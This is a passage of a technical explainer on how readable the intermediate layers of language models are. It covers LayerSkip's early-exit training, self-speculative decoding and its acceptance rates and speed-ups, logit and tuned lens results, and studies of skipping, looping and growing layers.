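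The perplexities on books are even harder to interpret. The original Llama 3.2 1B had a perplexity of 1.23 on selected books, so on average it gave the correct next token a probability of about 81%. It had probably memorised much of the text. After LayerSkip training, its perplexity was 2.39. The exit losses may have interfered with the memorised passages, or the model may have forgotten them while it learned from other text.

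Two fine-tuning experiments have better controls, because the ordinary versions were trained on the same data with the same learning rate. In one, Elhoushi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 1 7B on 5.2 billion tokens of code with $e_{\text{scale}}$ at its maximum of 1. With both layer dropout and exit losses, the earlier layers were clearly more accurate than the ordinary version's and the last layer was almost as accurate, so the exit losses did little harm in this case.

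In the other experiment, a 24-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to turn requests to a digital assistant into structured commands. Its final accuracy fell from 85.9% to 82.9%. This run used the gradual schedule, so all exits were active for the second half of training, when the last exit had only 12% of the loss weight. That may be why the drop was larger here, though the two experiments differ in many other ways.

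The early exits can also improve a lot when the task is narrow, as in the command task. They produced no fully correct commands without LayerSkip, but with it the exit after layer 12 got 79.4% right and the exit after layer 18 got 83.3%, slightly more than the last layer. The exit after layer 6 scored 62.9% on the full test set but only 29.8% in a separate test on 100 examples, so its figure is much less certain.

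### Each component on its own

In the continued pretraining experiments, Elhoushi and colleagues compared the original models only with models trained using the full recipe. To separate the effects of the components, they also trained models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters from scratch on 26 billion tokens, in four versions: ordinary, with layer dropout, with exit losses, and with both. Each component made the earlier layers more accurate than those of the ordinary model. At the last layer, the modified versions did slightly worse on some tasks and better on others, but these models were trained on so little text that every version scored close to chance on several multiple-choice tests.

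Exiting after layer 24 of 32, the ordinary 7B model answered a prompt about Egypt's capital by repeating a phrase. The version with dropout invented a place called "Egypt City" and soon began to repeat itself too. The version with exit losses wrote a coherent list of sights, and the version with both correctly named Cairo. This is only one prompt, so the order may be partly luck, but it fits the expectation that an exit loss affects direct readability more than light dropout does.

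The versions with dropout also used a higher learning rate of $8 \times 10^{-4}$ for both sizes, compared with $4 \times 10^{-4}$ for the ordinary 1.5B model and $3 \times 10^{-4}$ for the ordinary 7B model. Elhoushi and colleagues say that layer dropout needs a higher rate to maintain accuracy. Because the learning rate changed too, these runs do not isolate the effect of dropout. It is safer to compare the exit-loss version with the ordinary one.

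### Readability falls as training data increases

The most informative experiment for ordinary training is an ablation, a test that leaves out parts of a method, on the 24-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters. Elhoushi and colleagues trained the same four versions from scratch for 50,000 steps on about 26, 52 or 105 billion tokens. They measured perplexity on unseen source code at layer 12 and at the last layer.

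More data improved the last layer, as expected. In the ordinary model, however, the middle layer's perplexity rose sharply with the amount of data, which surprised the researchers. Layer dropout reduced the rise, and the exit losses prevented it. The paper plots these results on a scale that runs to 600 for the middle layer, while the last-layer values lie between about 2.6 and 2.9 for all versions and amounts of data. That last-layer range is only about 0.11 wide in cross-entropy, so the exit losses could have worsened the final prediction by at most about that much here.

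In these runs, ordinary training did not keep the middle layer in the output head's format, and better final predictions came with worse direct readings. Readability did not compete strongly with the final loss, because a small additional loss preserved it. Layer 12 received less than 1% of the loss weight, assuming the last exit was always active and the settings matched those of the other 1.5B runs.

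The cause of the rise is less clear. Elhoushi and colleagues trained every model for the same number of steps and varied the amount of data by using 32, 64 or 128 GPUs, with four sequences on each. The largest run therefore had batches four times as large as the smallest, and larger batches make gradients less noisy. The middle layers may have changed because the model saw more text, because the updates were less noisy, or both. The plot also compares finished models, so it doesn't show how one model changed during training. Checkpoints from a single run, such as those of the Pythia models, are better suited to that.

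The released Llama models give some support to the explanation based on data. According to Elhoushi and colleagues, Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 8 trillion, and the middle layers of Llama 3 are far less readable. But Llama 2 7B and 13B were trained on the same number of tokens, and their middle-layer perplexities on source code were 968 and 65.8. Size, architecture or the number of tokens per parameter must therefore also matter.

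The effect of dropout is surprising because dropout rarely removes many layers at once. Even at the last step, when the drop rates are highest, the chance that all of the upper 12 layers are missing is about 1 in $10^{14}$. The effect may pass down from one layer to the next. When the last layer is dropped, the output head receives the second-last layer's vector, which encourages that layer to use the head's format. Lower layers must then produce vectors that still work when one of the layers after them is missing. The higher learning rate could also have contributed, if the ablation used the same rates as the other runs from scratch. It is unlikely to be the only cause, because rising drop rates also improved early exits in *Don't Drop Dropout*, with more careful tuning.

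The perplexity at the middle layer could also have risen without the layer losing information. In the toy model with the quarter-turn, applying the output head to the middle vectors gives a perplexity of 4.7. Suppose further training doubles the length of all the vectors and changes nothing else. The perplexity of the final prediction falls from 1.05 to 1.002, because the scores for the right answers go up. But at the middle layer, the head now gives wrong answers more probability, and the perplexity rises to 20, even though the layer holds the same answer in the same orientation. In a real model, the final normalisation would cancel a change in length, but larger weights in the output head would have the same effect.

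A tuned lens trained separately at each amount of data could show whether layer 12 really lost predictions. Elhoushi and colleagues did not run this test, but the LayerSkip versions of several Llama models, with up to 70 billion parameters, are public. If a tuned lens on layer 16 of the original Llama 2 7B reached a Wikipedia perplexity near 8, that would indicate that LayerSkip had mostly made an existing prediction readable. A much higher perplexity would suggest that the lower half of the network had learned to predict better, although it could also mean that the lens, an affine map, is too simple to extract everything the original layer contains.

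## Self-speculative decoding as a test of early predictions

Elhoushi and colleagues designed LayerSkip to speed up text generation, but its decoding method also tests the early layers by comparing predictions read from an early layer with the full model's at the same positions.

### Drafting and checking

A language model normally needs one pass through all its layers for every token it writes. Most of the time in each pass goes into moving the weights to the processor, so a pass over a dozen tokens takes little longer than a pass over one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues note in *Draft & Verify* (2023) that Llama 2 13B can take up to 100 times as long to write 128 tokens one by one as to process 128 in a single pass. Speculative decoding exploits this difference by having a faster, less accurate model draft several tokens, which the main model then checks in one pass.

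In self-speculative decoding, the drafting model is a part of the main model. LayerSkip's version repeats four steps:

1. Run only the first $E$ of the model's $L$ layers, apply the output head and take the top token as a draft. Add it to the text and continue until there are $d$ drafts.
2. Run the remaining $L-E$ layers on all the drafts at once to get the full model's prediction at each position.
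3. Keep the drafts up to the first disagreement and put the full model's token there. If every draft matches, add the full model's next token as a bonus.
4. Delete the stored results for rejected drafts and start again.

For example, suppose the draft tokens after "The capital of Egypt is" are "Cairo", ",", "which", "lies" and "in", and the full model predicts the same tokens except the last, where it predicts "on". The round adds five tokens, four from the draft and one from the full model.

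The second step can begin at layer $E+1$ because the program saves the attention keys and values from the first $E$ layers, along with layer $E$'s output for each drafted token. Elhoushi and colleagues found that this reuse cut the time per token by 5 to 11% on a CPU.

Under greedy decoding, in which a model always picks its top token, self-speculative decoding produces the same text as the full model alone, though rounding errors can cause small differences. The first token of each round is always the full model's top token, because a draft token that doesn't match it is replaced. Each prediction depends only on earlier tokens, so once the first token is right, the check on the second is valid too, and so on up to the first disagreement.

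If a model samples tokens at random instead, the check accepts a drafted token with probability $\min(1, p/q)$, where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the full model and the drafting model gave it. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) uses the average of this quantity as the acceptance rate. This average equals $\sum_v \min(p_v, q_v)$, the overlap between the two distributions, so it reflects all the tokens rather than only the top ones. Elhoushi and colleagues used greedy decoding in all their experiments.

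### What the acceptance rate measures

A layer's output depends only on the layers below it, so the first $E$ layers compute the same vectors whether or not the rest of the model runs. When LayerSkip drafts a token after confirmed text, the draft is therefore the top token of the logit lens at layer $E$. The acceptance rate tests direct readability by comparing drafts with the model's final predictions, not with the correct answers, so a mistake shared by layer $E$ and the final layer counts as a success.

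The test also uses text the model generates, which can differ a lot from the human-written text on which researchers usually measure perplexity, especially if the model repeats itself.

Published acceptance rates do not all mean the same thing. *Factorization-Guided Training and Inference for Diffusion-Drafted Speculative Decoding* (2026) distinguishes the probability $a_k$ that the full model accepts the $k$-th draft, given that it accepted all earlier ones, from the probability $S(k)$ that the first $k$ drafts all survive:

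$$S(k) = a_1 a_2 \cdots a_k$$

The share of drafts kept is the average of $S(1), \dots, S(d)$. It falls as drafts get longer even if each $a_k$ stays the same, because one error discards everything after it. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022) instead defines the acceptance rate as a probability for each token. If this probability is a constant $\alpha$ and the tokens are independent, a round produces on average

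$$\frac{1-\alpha^{d+1}}{1-\alpha}$$

tokens, including the one from the full model.

Elhoushi and colleagues define acceptance rate as "how often verification accepts each of the draft tokens", which can be read in two ways. Here, it means the share of all drafted tokens that the full model keeps, and their measured speeds fit this reading much better than the other.

### The speed calculation for Llama 2 7B

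When summarising news articles, the LayerSkip version of Llama 2 7B drafted 12 tokens at a time with the first 8 of its 32 layers, and the acceptance rate was 68.9%. If that rate is the share of drafted tokens kept, each round keeps 8.3 of them on average and the full model adds one more, for a total of 9.3.

With a separate drafting model, a round costs $1 + dc$ full passes, where $c$ is the cost of one draft relative to a full pass, according to *Beneath the Tokens* (2026). For $d = 12$ and $c = 8/32$, that would be 4 passes. LayerSkip doesn't have to repeat the first eight layers during the check, which saves a quarter of a pass. Wen and Feng (2026), in *SpecBound*, another self-speculative method, use a formula that includes this saving:

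$$\frac{dE + L - E}{L} = \frac{12 \times 8 + 24}{32} = 3.75$$

The ideal gain is therefore 9.3 divided by 3.75, or about 2.5 times. If 68.9% were instead a constant probability for each token, a round would produce only 3.2 tokens for the same 3.75 passes, and decoding would be slower than normal. The same calculation for the model's other two tasks, both also with an exit after layer 8, gives:

| Task | Drafts per round | Acceptance rate | Ideal gain if the rate is the share kept | Ideal gain if it is a constant probability per token | Reported speed-up |
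|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (CNN/DM) | 12 | 68.9% | 2.5× | 0.85× | 1.86× |
| Very short news summaries (XSum) | 12 | 54.6% | 2.0× | 0.59× | 1.54× |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 6 | 67.1% | 2.2× | 1.3× | 1.83× |

In all three cases, the reported speed-up is about 75 to 80% of the ideal gain for the share kept. Part of the shortfall comes from work that does not shrink with the number of layers, such as applying the output head. For example, exiting after layer 8 without any checks was 3.7 times as fast as ordinary decoding, not 4. The formula also leaves out the twelfth draft's pass through the first eight layers, which must happen before the model can predict the token after it.

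On the first task, ordinary decoding produced 62.7 tokens per second and self-speculative decoding produced 127.9. The ratio is 2.04, but the reported speed-up is 1.86. Elhoushi and colleagues averaged tokens per second over texts but based the speed-up on the average time per token, which may explain the difference. For example, two texts generated at 50 and 200 tokens per second have an average speed of 125, but their average time per token is 12.5 milliseconds, which corresponds to 80 tokens per second.

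If layer 8 were equally likely to agree with the last layer at every position, it would have to agree about 94% of the time to keep an average of 68.9% of the 12 drafts in each round. That is surprisingly high for a layer only a quarter of the way up, but agreement probably comes in streaks. Suppose the text in 62% of rounds is so predictable that every draft matches, and in the other rounds each draft matches 70% of the time. The share kept is still about 69%, but the average agreement is only 89%.

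### Speed and readability in the command parser

Elhoushi and colleagues also tested the 24-layer model that turns requests into structured commands, with eight drafts per round:

| Exit after layer | Acceptance rate | Ideal gain | Measured speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 76.0% | 2.6× | 2.0× |
| 12 | about 97% | 2.0× | 1.64× |
| 18 | 98.9% | 1.4× | 1.24× |

By layer 12, the top token almost always matched the final layer's. The commands' fixed structure probably makes many of their tokens easy to predict. All three exits gave 82.9% accuracy, as expected if the full model corrects every wrong draft. Self-speculative decoding guarantees only that the output matches that of the model checking the drafts. Here, that model was less accurate after LayerSkip training than the ordinary parser.

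The fastest exit, layer 6, was also the least accurate. It made more mistakes than layer 12, but each draft took half as much computation. Similarly, a version of Llama 1 7B fine-tuned on code reached a speed-up of 1.82 times with an acceptance rate of only 45%, because it drafted with 6 of its 32 layers. Speed-up is therefore not a reliable measure of readability unless the exit layer and the number of drafts are the same.

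### Drafting with ordinary models

Some methods draft with part of an ordinary model and need no special training. Draft & Verify skips attention and feed-forward steps in the middle of the stack, and selects the two kinds separately. Llama 2 13B has 40 layers, or 80 such steps. Zhang and colleagues tried 1,000 combinations of skipped steps to find the one with the shortest average time per confirmed token. Decoding was fastest when the drafts skipped about half the steps, and the speed-up fell noticeably when they skipped more than 42. Some combinations made decoding slower than normal. Across several Llama 2 models and their fine-tuned versions, the speed-ups ranged from 1.2 to 1.99 times, with the highest for the 70B model.

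A different kind of search appears in *CLaSp* (2025), which chooses the skipped layers again as the text develops. After a check, the program has the full model's vector $h_i$ at every depth for the last accepted token. It then looks for a shorter route that stays close to those vectors. Let $g(i,j)$ be the closest vector it has found to $h_i$ with $j$ of the first $i$ layers skipped. There are two candidates for $g(i,j)$:

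- skip layer $i$ and keep $g(i-1, j-1)$ unchanged;
- run layer $i$ on $g(i-1, j)$.

The program keeps the candidate with the higher cosine similarity to $h_i$. After reaching the top layer, it traces its choices back to find which layers to skip. This method is not guaranteed to find the best combination, but in a test on the 12 middle layers of Llama 3 8B, with the first ten and last ten layers always kept, its results were very close to those of an exhaustive search.

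CLaSp skips 50 to 60% of the layers. On six tasks with greedy decoding, its average speed-up was 1.24 times for Llama 3 8B and 1.67 times for the 70B model. In the same tests, Draft & Verify reached 1.14 and 1.47, and SWIFT, which adjusts its choice of layers as it handles more requests, reached 1.11 and 1.28.

These results contrast sharply with direct readings of the same models. On Wikipedia text, direct readings halfway up Llama 3 8B are little better than uniform guesses over the vocabulary, yet CLaSp's drafts, which use half of this model's layers or fewer, give between 3.7 and 6.2 tokens per round. Direct readings halfway up Llama 2 13B have a perplexity of 507, but Zhang and colleagues report that the full model kept 92% of the drafts when drafting stopped at uncertain tokens. Perplexity and acceptance are different measures, and the texts differ, but the gap is too large for these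 differences to explain fully.

The likely reason is that later layers still process the vector before it reaches the output head. Both searches can drop the last layers, but they mainly target intermediate ones. Their success shows that later layers still work when some earlier layers are skipped, which can be true even if no middle layer is directly readable. The SimLens experiments, which pass a middle vector through the remaining layers of an ordinary model, are consistent with this. Across six combinations of model and question set, Ma and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 68.4% with this method and 25.2% when they applied the output head directly to the same layers.

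SpecBound drafts from the early layers of ordinary models, but it needs trained output heads. Wen and Feng froze Vicuna and CodeLlama models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and trained a small head for each intermediate layer. Each draft uses at most ten layers. If no head is confident enough by then, drafting stops and the full model takes over. The average speed-up was about 2.15 times for both Vicuna models. Trained heads can therefore recover many early predictions within the first ten layers, although this method drafts only the tokens about which a head is confident.

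The early heads were also often confident about wrong tokens. Wen and Feng suggest this happens because ordinary training scores only the last layer's predictions. A mismatch between the layer and the output head can't be the whole cause, because each head was trained on its own layer.

### Comparing ordinary and specially trained versions

The natural control for LayerSkip would be the acceptance rate of drafts from layer 8 of the original Llama 2 7B. Elhoushi and colleagues compare self-speculative decoding only with ordinary decoding by the original model, so their results do not show how much the training raised the acceptance rate. The original model's very high perplexity at layer 16 suggests that it would have drafted poorly from layer 8.

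*LayerSkip* reports larger speed-ups than Draft & Verify on Llama 2 13B for longer news summaries (1.81 times against 1.56) but smaller ones for very short summaries (1.34 against 1.48). An ordinary model that skips suitable layers can therefore speed up decoding about as much as a model trained for early exit. *Don't Drop Dropout* compared models trained with and without layer dropout directly, using the same layer search on both, and found larger speed-ups with dropout. However, this again measures how well a model tolerates skipped layers.

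In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) rated ordinary models and models tuned for early exit on the same scale. Each layer's rating combined how similar its output was to the final output with the share of layers that exiting there would save, but it did not count accepted drafts. They also let ordinary models exit at the first layer whose token scores were similar enough to the final scores, which required knowing the final scores in advance. Llama 2 7B could skip only 4.7% of its layers on exam questions and 2.1% on school mathematics without losing more than five percentage points of accuracy.

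That is much less than the 27% that Elhoushi and colleagues found for Llama 1 7B on one programming prompt. The two studies used different models, tasks and criteria. Elhoushi and colleagues needed only the top token to match, while Wei and colleagues compared the scores of the whole vocabulary. Greedy speculative decoding also needs only the top token to match, so the acceptance rate can be high even when the early probabilities are far from the final ones.

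### Easy tokens, draft length and hardware

Most tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict from what comes just before. In one of Wen and Feng's examples, a model writes a blog post about a trip to Hawaii. The model needs its deep layers to predict the "H" of "Hawaii", but its shallow layers already predict the next part of the word, "aw", and several tokens after it correctly. An early layer's average accuracy over all tokens can therefore be high even if it gets most of the choices that determine the content wrong.

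When the LayerSkip version of Llama 2 7B exited at layer 8 without checks by the full model, it scored only 0.012 on ROUGE-2, which measures how many word pairs a summary shares with a reference. The same model scored 0.078 with self-speculative decoding. The early exit scored much lower even though the full model had kept 68.9% of that layer's drafts during self-speculative decoding. The full model corrects each mistake there before the next round, whereas an early exit on its own has to continue from its mistakes.

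The number of drafts changes the acceptance rate even when the model and the skipped layers stay the same. Zhang and colleagues varied it for Llama 2 13B:

| Drafts per round | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 92.4% | 86.5% | 80.7% | 74.8% |
| Speed-up | 1.37× | 1.44× | 1.42× | 1.36× |

Most of this drop comes from counting discarded drafts. If each draft had a constant 95% chance of matching after a correct prefix, the share kept would fall from about 93% with two drafts to 80% with eight. Only the remaining few points suggest that later drafts are less reliable.

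Random sampling reduces the gains further. At a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, CLaSp's average speed-up on Llama 3 8B fell from 1.24 to 1.08, and SWIFT made the model slower than ordinary decoding. The same acceptance rate can also produce a larger gain on one system than on another. *Inference economics of language models* estimates that, at a fixed cost per token, an 80% acceptance rate with a separate draft model raises throughput by 66% for Llama 3 70B but doubles it for Llama 3.1 405B.

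## What ordinary training does to the same layers

Most language models are trained without layer dropout or exit losses, so their middle layers show what the ordinary loss produces on its own. Researchers have measured direct readability, recoverability and usability in such models, and in a few cases have followed one model through its training.

### Direct readability across model generations

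Wei and colleagues argue that newer models offer fewer opportunities for early exit than older ones. Their evidence is the score that weighs each layer's similarity to the final output against the layers that an exit there would skip. If $w_l = (L-l)/L$ is the share skipped and $\tilde S_l$ is the cosine similarity, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the model's score averages a weighted geometric mean of the two:

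$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{l=1}^{L-1} \tilde S_l^{\,\alpha}\, w_l^{\,1-\alpha}$$

The formula compares vectors in the residual stream, but Wei and colleagues later make the similarity of the token scores the main part of it, because the results of their exit experiments varied most clearly with that similarity.

Their oracle test measures the maximum number of layers a model could skip. Each token exits at the first layer whose token scores are similar enough to the final ones. They choose the similarity threshold that skips the most layers while lowering accuracy by at most five percentage points.

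| Model | Score | Layers skipped on exam questions (MMLU) | Layers skipped on school mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.52 | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.46 | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.47 | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.36 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.51 | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.59 | 7.26% | 4.48% |

None of these models can skip much, even with the final scores known in advance. The decline over time is less clear. In the Llama family, the score fell after Llama 2 and then stayed between 0.44 and 0.47. In the Qwen family, it rose with each generation, from 0.36 to 0.41 for Qwen2.5 and 0.51 for Qwen3. GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI released in 2025, scored highest, above all three models in the comparison that developers had adapted for early exit.

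Llama 2 7B is the only ordinary transformer in the comparison from before 2024, so the decline rests largely on one model. Without the adapted models and the Mamba models, which are not transformers, the seven models from Llama 3 8B to Gemma 3 average 0.43 and the six later ones average 0.48. GPT-OSS-20B is also an exception to the paper's conclusion that early exit suits mixture-of-experts models less well. These models send each token through only a few of many small feed-forward networks, called experts. GPT-OSS-20B's size may have helped, since larger models usually scored higher.

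The score is hard to interpret because Wei and colleagues do not give $\alpha$. If both parts count equally and the rescaling is $(1+S_l)/2$, a 32-layer model scores 0.47 when every earlier layer's output is at right angles to the final one, and 0.67 when they all match it exactly. Llama 3 8B's score of 0.46 would then mean almost no similarity on average. The LayerSkip version of the same model scores 0.54, so LayerSkip training raised the score by only 0.08 even though it made the middle layer far more directly readable.

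Cosine similarity can also be high when two predictions disagree. Adding the same number to every token's score leaves the probabilities unchanged but can raise the cosine similarity between two score vectors. In the toy model, the scores (3, 0) and (0, 3) give opposite answers, each with a probability of 95%, and their cosine is 0. Adding 10 to every score gives (13, 10) and (10, 13), which have the same probabilities as before but a cosine of 0.97. Something similar may happen in GPT-OSS-20B, where the token scores at every depth have a high cosine similarity to the final ones, while the top ten tokens change more from layer to layer.

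Similarity between the vectors themselves is also a poor guide to their effect on the output. Gu, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Lexical Reference Frames* (2026) on two recent open models, SmolLM3-3B and OLMo3-7B. They replaced the vector at one position with a vector from another position at the same layer, ran the remaining layers and measured how much the output changed. The rank correlation between this change and the cosine distance between the two vectors was only 0.27 in SmolLM3 and 0.28 in OLMo3.

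### Direct readability during training

Checkpoints from a single training run isolate the effect of training better than comparisons between finished models, which also differ in size, data and design. Wei and colleagues compared checkpoints of Pythia-12B and found that early in training, each layer's similarity to the last layer rises almost linearly with depth. By the final checkpoint, at step 143,000, similarity is low throughout the middle layers and rises steeply near the end. They conclude that the middle layers specialise and that the last ones determine the final prediction.

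The straight line does not mean that the young model's middle layers were readable. Suppose that every layer adds a vector of the same length at right angles to all the others, as random vectors in a large space nearly are. Ignoring the initial vector, the similarity is then

$$\cos(h_l, h_L) = \sqrt{l/L}$$

which is already 0.71 halfway up, although no layer has predicted anything.

Gu and colleagues compared the logit lens reading at each layer with the model's final prediction. In SmolLM3-3B, the KL divergence between the two, averaged over layers, rose from 4.82 early in training to 29.06 in the finished model, and the share of positions where they had the same top token fell from 21% to 4%. In OLMo3-7B, the divergence rose from 2.32 to 5.66 and agreement fell from 27% to 15%. A uniform guess over 128,000 tokens has a divergence of at most 11.8 from any final prediction, so on average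 the output head decodes SmolLM3's middle layers into confident predictions of wrong tokens.

SmolLM3's readings got worse partly because it uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors into token scores. In its earliest layers, the logit lens therefore mostly returns the current token instead of the next one. OLMo3's readings also got worse, even though it has separate matrices.

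Some rise in divergence is unavoidable, because an untrained model makes vague predictions at every depth. In an untrained OLMo3, the divergence was only 0.52. Early in training, predictions at different depths may also agree more often because the model predicts common tokens more often. But SmolLM3's first released checkpoint comes well into its training, when this effect should be small. The decline in agreement also matches the rise in middle-layer perplexity in LayerSkip's ordinary models, but it doesn't rely on comparing runs with different batch sizes.

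Training a model to follow instructions may continue the trend. Wei and colleagues found that token scores approached their final values later in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B than in the base version. They suggest this is because instruction tuning optimises the final output directly, but ordinary pretraining does too. One pair of models is also weak evidence of how general the effect is.

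### Whether the middle layers hold a prediction

Poor direct readings could mean that the middle layers hold a prediction in another format, or that they have not formed one yet. The tuned lens gives evidence that they hold one in another format. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues found that the tuned lens gave interpretable predictions before layer 21, while the logit lens did not. Across models, tuned lens readings had much lower perplexity than logit lens readings and were closer to the model's final distribution. The model stays frozen, so the improvement comes entirely from the change of lens.

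Even with the tuned lens, early predictions are often wrong. Gupta and colleagues applied it to four models on Wikipedia text. After the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most common tokens, compared with 33% after the final layer. About 80% of these early predictions differed from the final layer's prediction, as did nearly all early predictions of rare tokens. Gupta and colleagues interpret the early predictions as statistical guesses that the model refines once it has more context.

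A tuned lens would also favour common tokens if it could not decode the layer at all. The best it could do then is use $b_l$ to reproduce the average of the model's final predictions, in which common tokens rank highest. The result alone therefore doesn't show whether the layer is making a rough guess or the lens cannot read it. Gupta and colleagues tested the lens with ablations and concluded that its readings reflect what the early layers contain.

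They also ran an experiment that doesn't depend on the lens. They took a vector from Pythia 6.9B while it judged the sentiment of a text and inserted it at the same layer while the model answered a multiple-choice exam question. With the vector inserted at an early layer, the model still answered A, B, C or D. At later layers, it answered "positive" or "negative" instead. The switch came at about the depth where the tuned lens first ranked all the permitted answers at the top, usually within the first half of the model. By that depth, the vector determines the kind of answer the model gives, but tuned lens readings suggest that the model takes many more layers to choose between the options.

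The number of layers a prediction needs also depends on the token. Function words such as "the" and "of" become the top-ranked prediction in early layers, while nouns and verbs need more layers. When the answer to a factual question has several tokens, the first token needs the most layers.

Gu and colleagues read a middle layer's vector by running it through the model's remaining layers. In the simplest version, the vector receives no new information from other positions. The program replaces each attention output with a typical value, estimated by linear regression on ordinary text. Averaged over layers, this gave the model's own top token at 64% of positions in both models. When the position could attend to earlier ones, but those earlier positions could not attend to each other, the figure rose to 86%. It was above 90% for vectors taken from about halfway up the model onward.

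For example, OLMo3-7B continues "A review of Boulter's performance in The" with "Guardian". Gu and colleagues checked every fourth layer of the model's 32. "Guardian" first appeared at layer 24 with the logit lens and at layer 16 with the reader with attention. At layer 12, that reader gave "Times", the model's second choice.

These figures overstate how much of the prediction the middle layers have already formed. The reader with attention matched the final top token at 42% of positions in SmolLM3 and 39% in OLMo3 even when it was applied to the initial token vectors, before any layer had run. The remaining layers must have computed those predictions. The method therefore mainly tests whether later layers can use a vector. A tuned lens is a single affine map, so it can do much less new computation.

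The same experiments suggest that middle layers have a more complicated format than the toy model's quarter-turn. For any vector and token, the token's final score rises fastest when the vector is changed slightly in a particular direction. In SmolLM3 and OLMo3, the directions for the same token in different texts had an average cosine similarity, $\kappa$, of only about 0.1 at mid-depth. If the middle layer were simply rotated, the direction would be the same in every text, and one map per layer could undo the rotation.

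This limits how well any fixed direction can follow them. If $\hat b_1, \dots, \hat b_m$ are the directions in $m$ texts, $\bar b$ is their average and $r$ is a fixed direction, all of length 1 except $\bar b$, then

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} r\cdot \hat b_i = r\cdot\bar b \le \|\bar b\| \approx \sqrt{\kappa}$$

when $m$ is large. At mid-depth, the limit is 0.30 for SmolLM3 and 0.35 for OLMo3. It applies to directions and not to predictions, so a tuned lens might still match the final distribution well. Gu and colleagues left the tuned lens out of their comparison.

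The output head's directions also fit the middle layers poorly. After layer 16 of OLMo3, they were on average 75 degrees away from the directions that raised each token's score, and four layers before the output the gap was still at least 41 degrees. The mismatch was much smaller early in training. The identity path in the gradient pushes every layer towards the output head's format, but in the middle layers of a trained model it is evidently only weakly aligned with the full gradient.

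### Removing and swapping layers

Later layers can often use vectors that the output head cannot decode. Veit and colleagues began this line of research in 2016 by deleting individual blocks from trained image networks. In the language models that Lad and colleagues tested, deleting one layer or swapping two neighbouring layers left most predictions unchanged.

A model that tolerates the loss of any one layer cannot necessarily exit early. If removing any one layer preserved 95% of the top predictions, and the errors accumulated independently, removing 16 layers would preserve only 44%. The damage from removing several layers also depends on which ones go and how researchers measure it. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), Gromov and colleagues removed runs of neighbouring layers, up to half the layers in some models, with little loss on question answering. But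 they gave the shortened models a small amount of fine-tuning before testing them, which can teach the remaining layers to work together again.

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) found that skipping a layer in the upper half of a model affected later computation and the output much less than skipping one in the lower half. This is consistent with the oracle test, in which Llama 3 8B could skip almost nothing, because skipping one upper layer leaves the others in place. These include the last few layers, which put the vector into the output head's format, whereas an early exit removes those final layers too.

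### Models that reuse or copy layers

Some models train with repeated layers and no exit loss. A looped model runs the same block of layers several times in each pass. A depth-grown model starts shallow. During training, the developers insert copies of its middle layers, and these copies then learn separately.

Looping could make middle layers more readable without any extra loss, because the layer that ends each round is also the one that feeds the output head. Lee, Biloki and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models*, tested this on small models, all trained with the same total amount of computation. Each token could exit once the output head's prediction was certain enough. Looped models could exit only at the end of a round, while ordinary ones could exit after any layer. The table gives the perplexity for different savings in computation:

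| Model | No early exit | 10% saved | 20% saved | 30% saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 16 layers | 34.8 | 55.4 | 112.6 | 272.6 |
| 8 layers, run twice | 36.2 | 50.2 | 84.3 | 156.0 |
| Ordinary with experts, 16 layers | 34.8 | 75.7 | 167.5 | 369.2 |
| 8 layers with experts, run twice | 35.9 | 51.0 | 89.7 | 182.6 |
| 2 layers with experts, run eight times | 37.3 | 42.0 | 57.6 | 153.5 |

The looped models are slightly worse at full depth but lose much less from early exits. Halfway through the looped mixture-of-experts model, about 65% of tokens had a prediction close to the final one, compared with about 30% in its ordinary counterpart. The threshold for "close" was generous, though. If the final layer is certain of a token, a middle layer's prediction counts as close if it gives that token a probability of at least about 30%.

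Lee and colleagues attribute the advantage to the architecture rather than learning. But looping alone does not guarantee readable vectors. *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (2026) reports that the looped model Nanbeige-4.2-3B, which has no early-exit training, produced degenerate text and scored zero when it stopped after the first of its two rounds. That test was harsher, because every token had to exit early and mistakes could build up over a whole answer. The vector after the first round also has to serve as input for the second, and a format that works for that may not suit the output head.

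Repeated layers can delay the prediction. *From Growing to Looping* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary 24-layer, 1.7-billion-parameter model with one grown and two looped models of the same effective depth. On a task that required tracking variables' values, tuned lens accuracy levelled off earlier in the ordinary model, while in the others it kept improving until the late layers. At those layers, the grown and looped models' top five tokens also overlapped less with their final top five than the ordinary model's did.

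The ordinary and grown models had the same final architecture and reached the same loss on unseen text, 1.96, but they formed their predictions at different depths. The way training builds up the network can therefore determine how the layers divide the work, even when the final predictions are equally good.

Growing evidently also helped blocks of layers work with their own output. Kapl and colleagues ran a block of four middle layers more than once at inference, which the models had never done in training. This as much as doubled the grown models' accuracy on a word-copying task, but rarely helped the ordinary model. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026), which studies the same kinds of model, suggests how this may come about. In a grown 36-layer model, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads, which continue patterns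 from earlier in the text, descended from two heads in the original four-layer model. Copies of these heads kept doing the same job at several depths, although their weights were free to diverge.

Reusing layers doesn't always make their order less important. When Kapl and colleagues swapped layers in the middle of each model, a model that ran the same four layers six times lost far more accuracy than the ordinary one. A looped model with four separate layers at each end was about as robust to the swaps as the ordinary model.

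### Gradual refinement and internal formats

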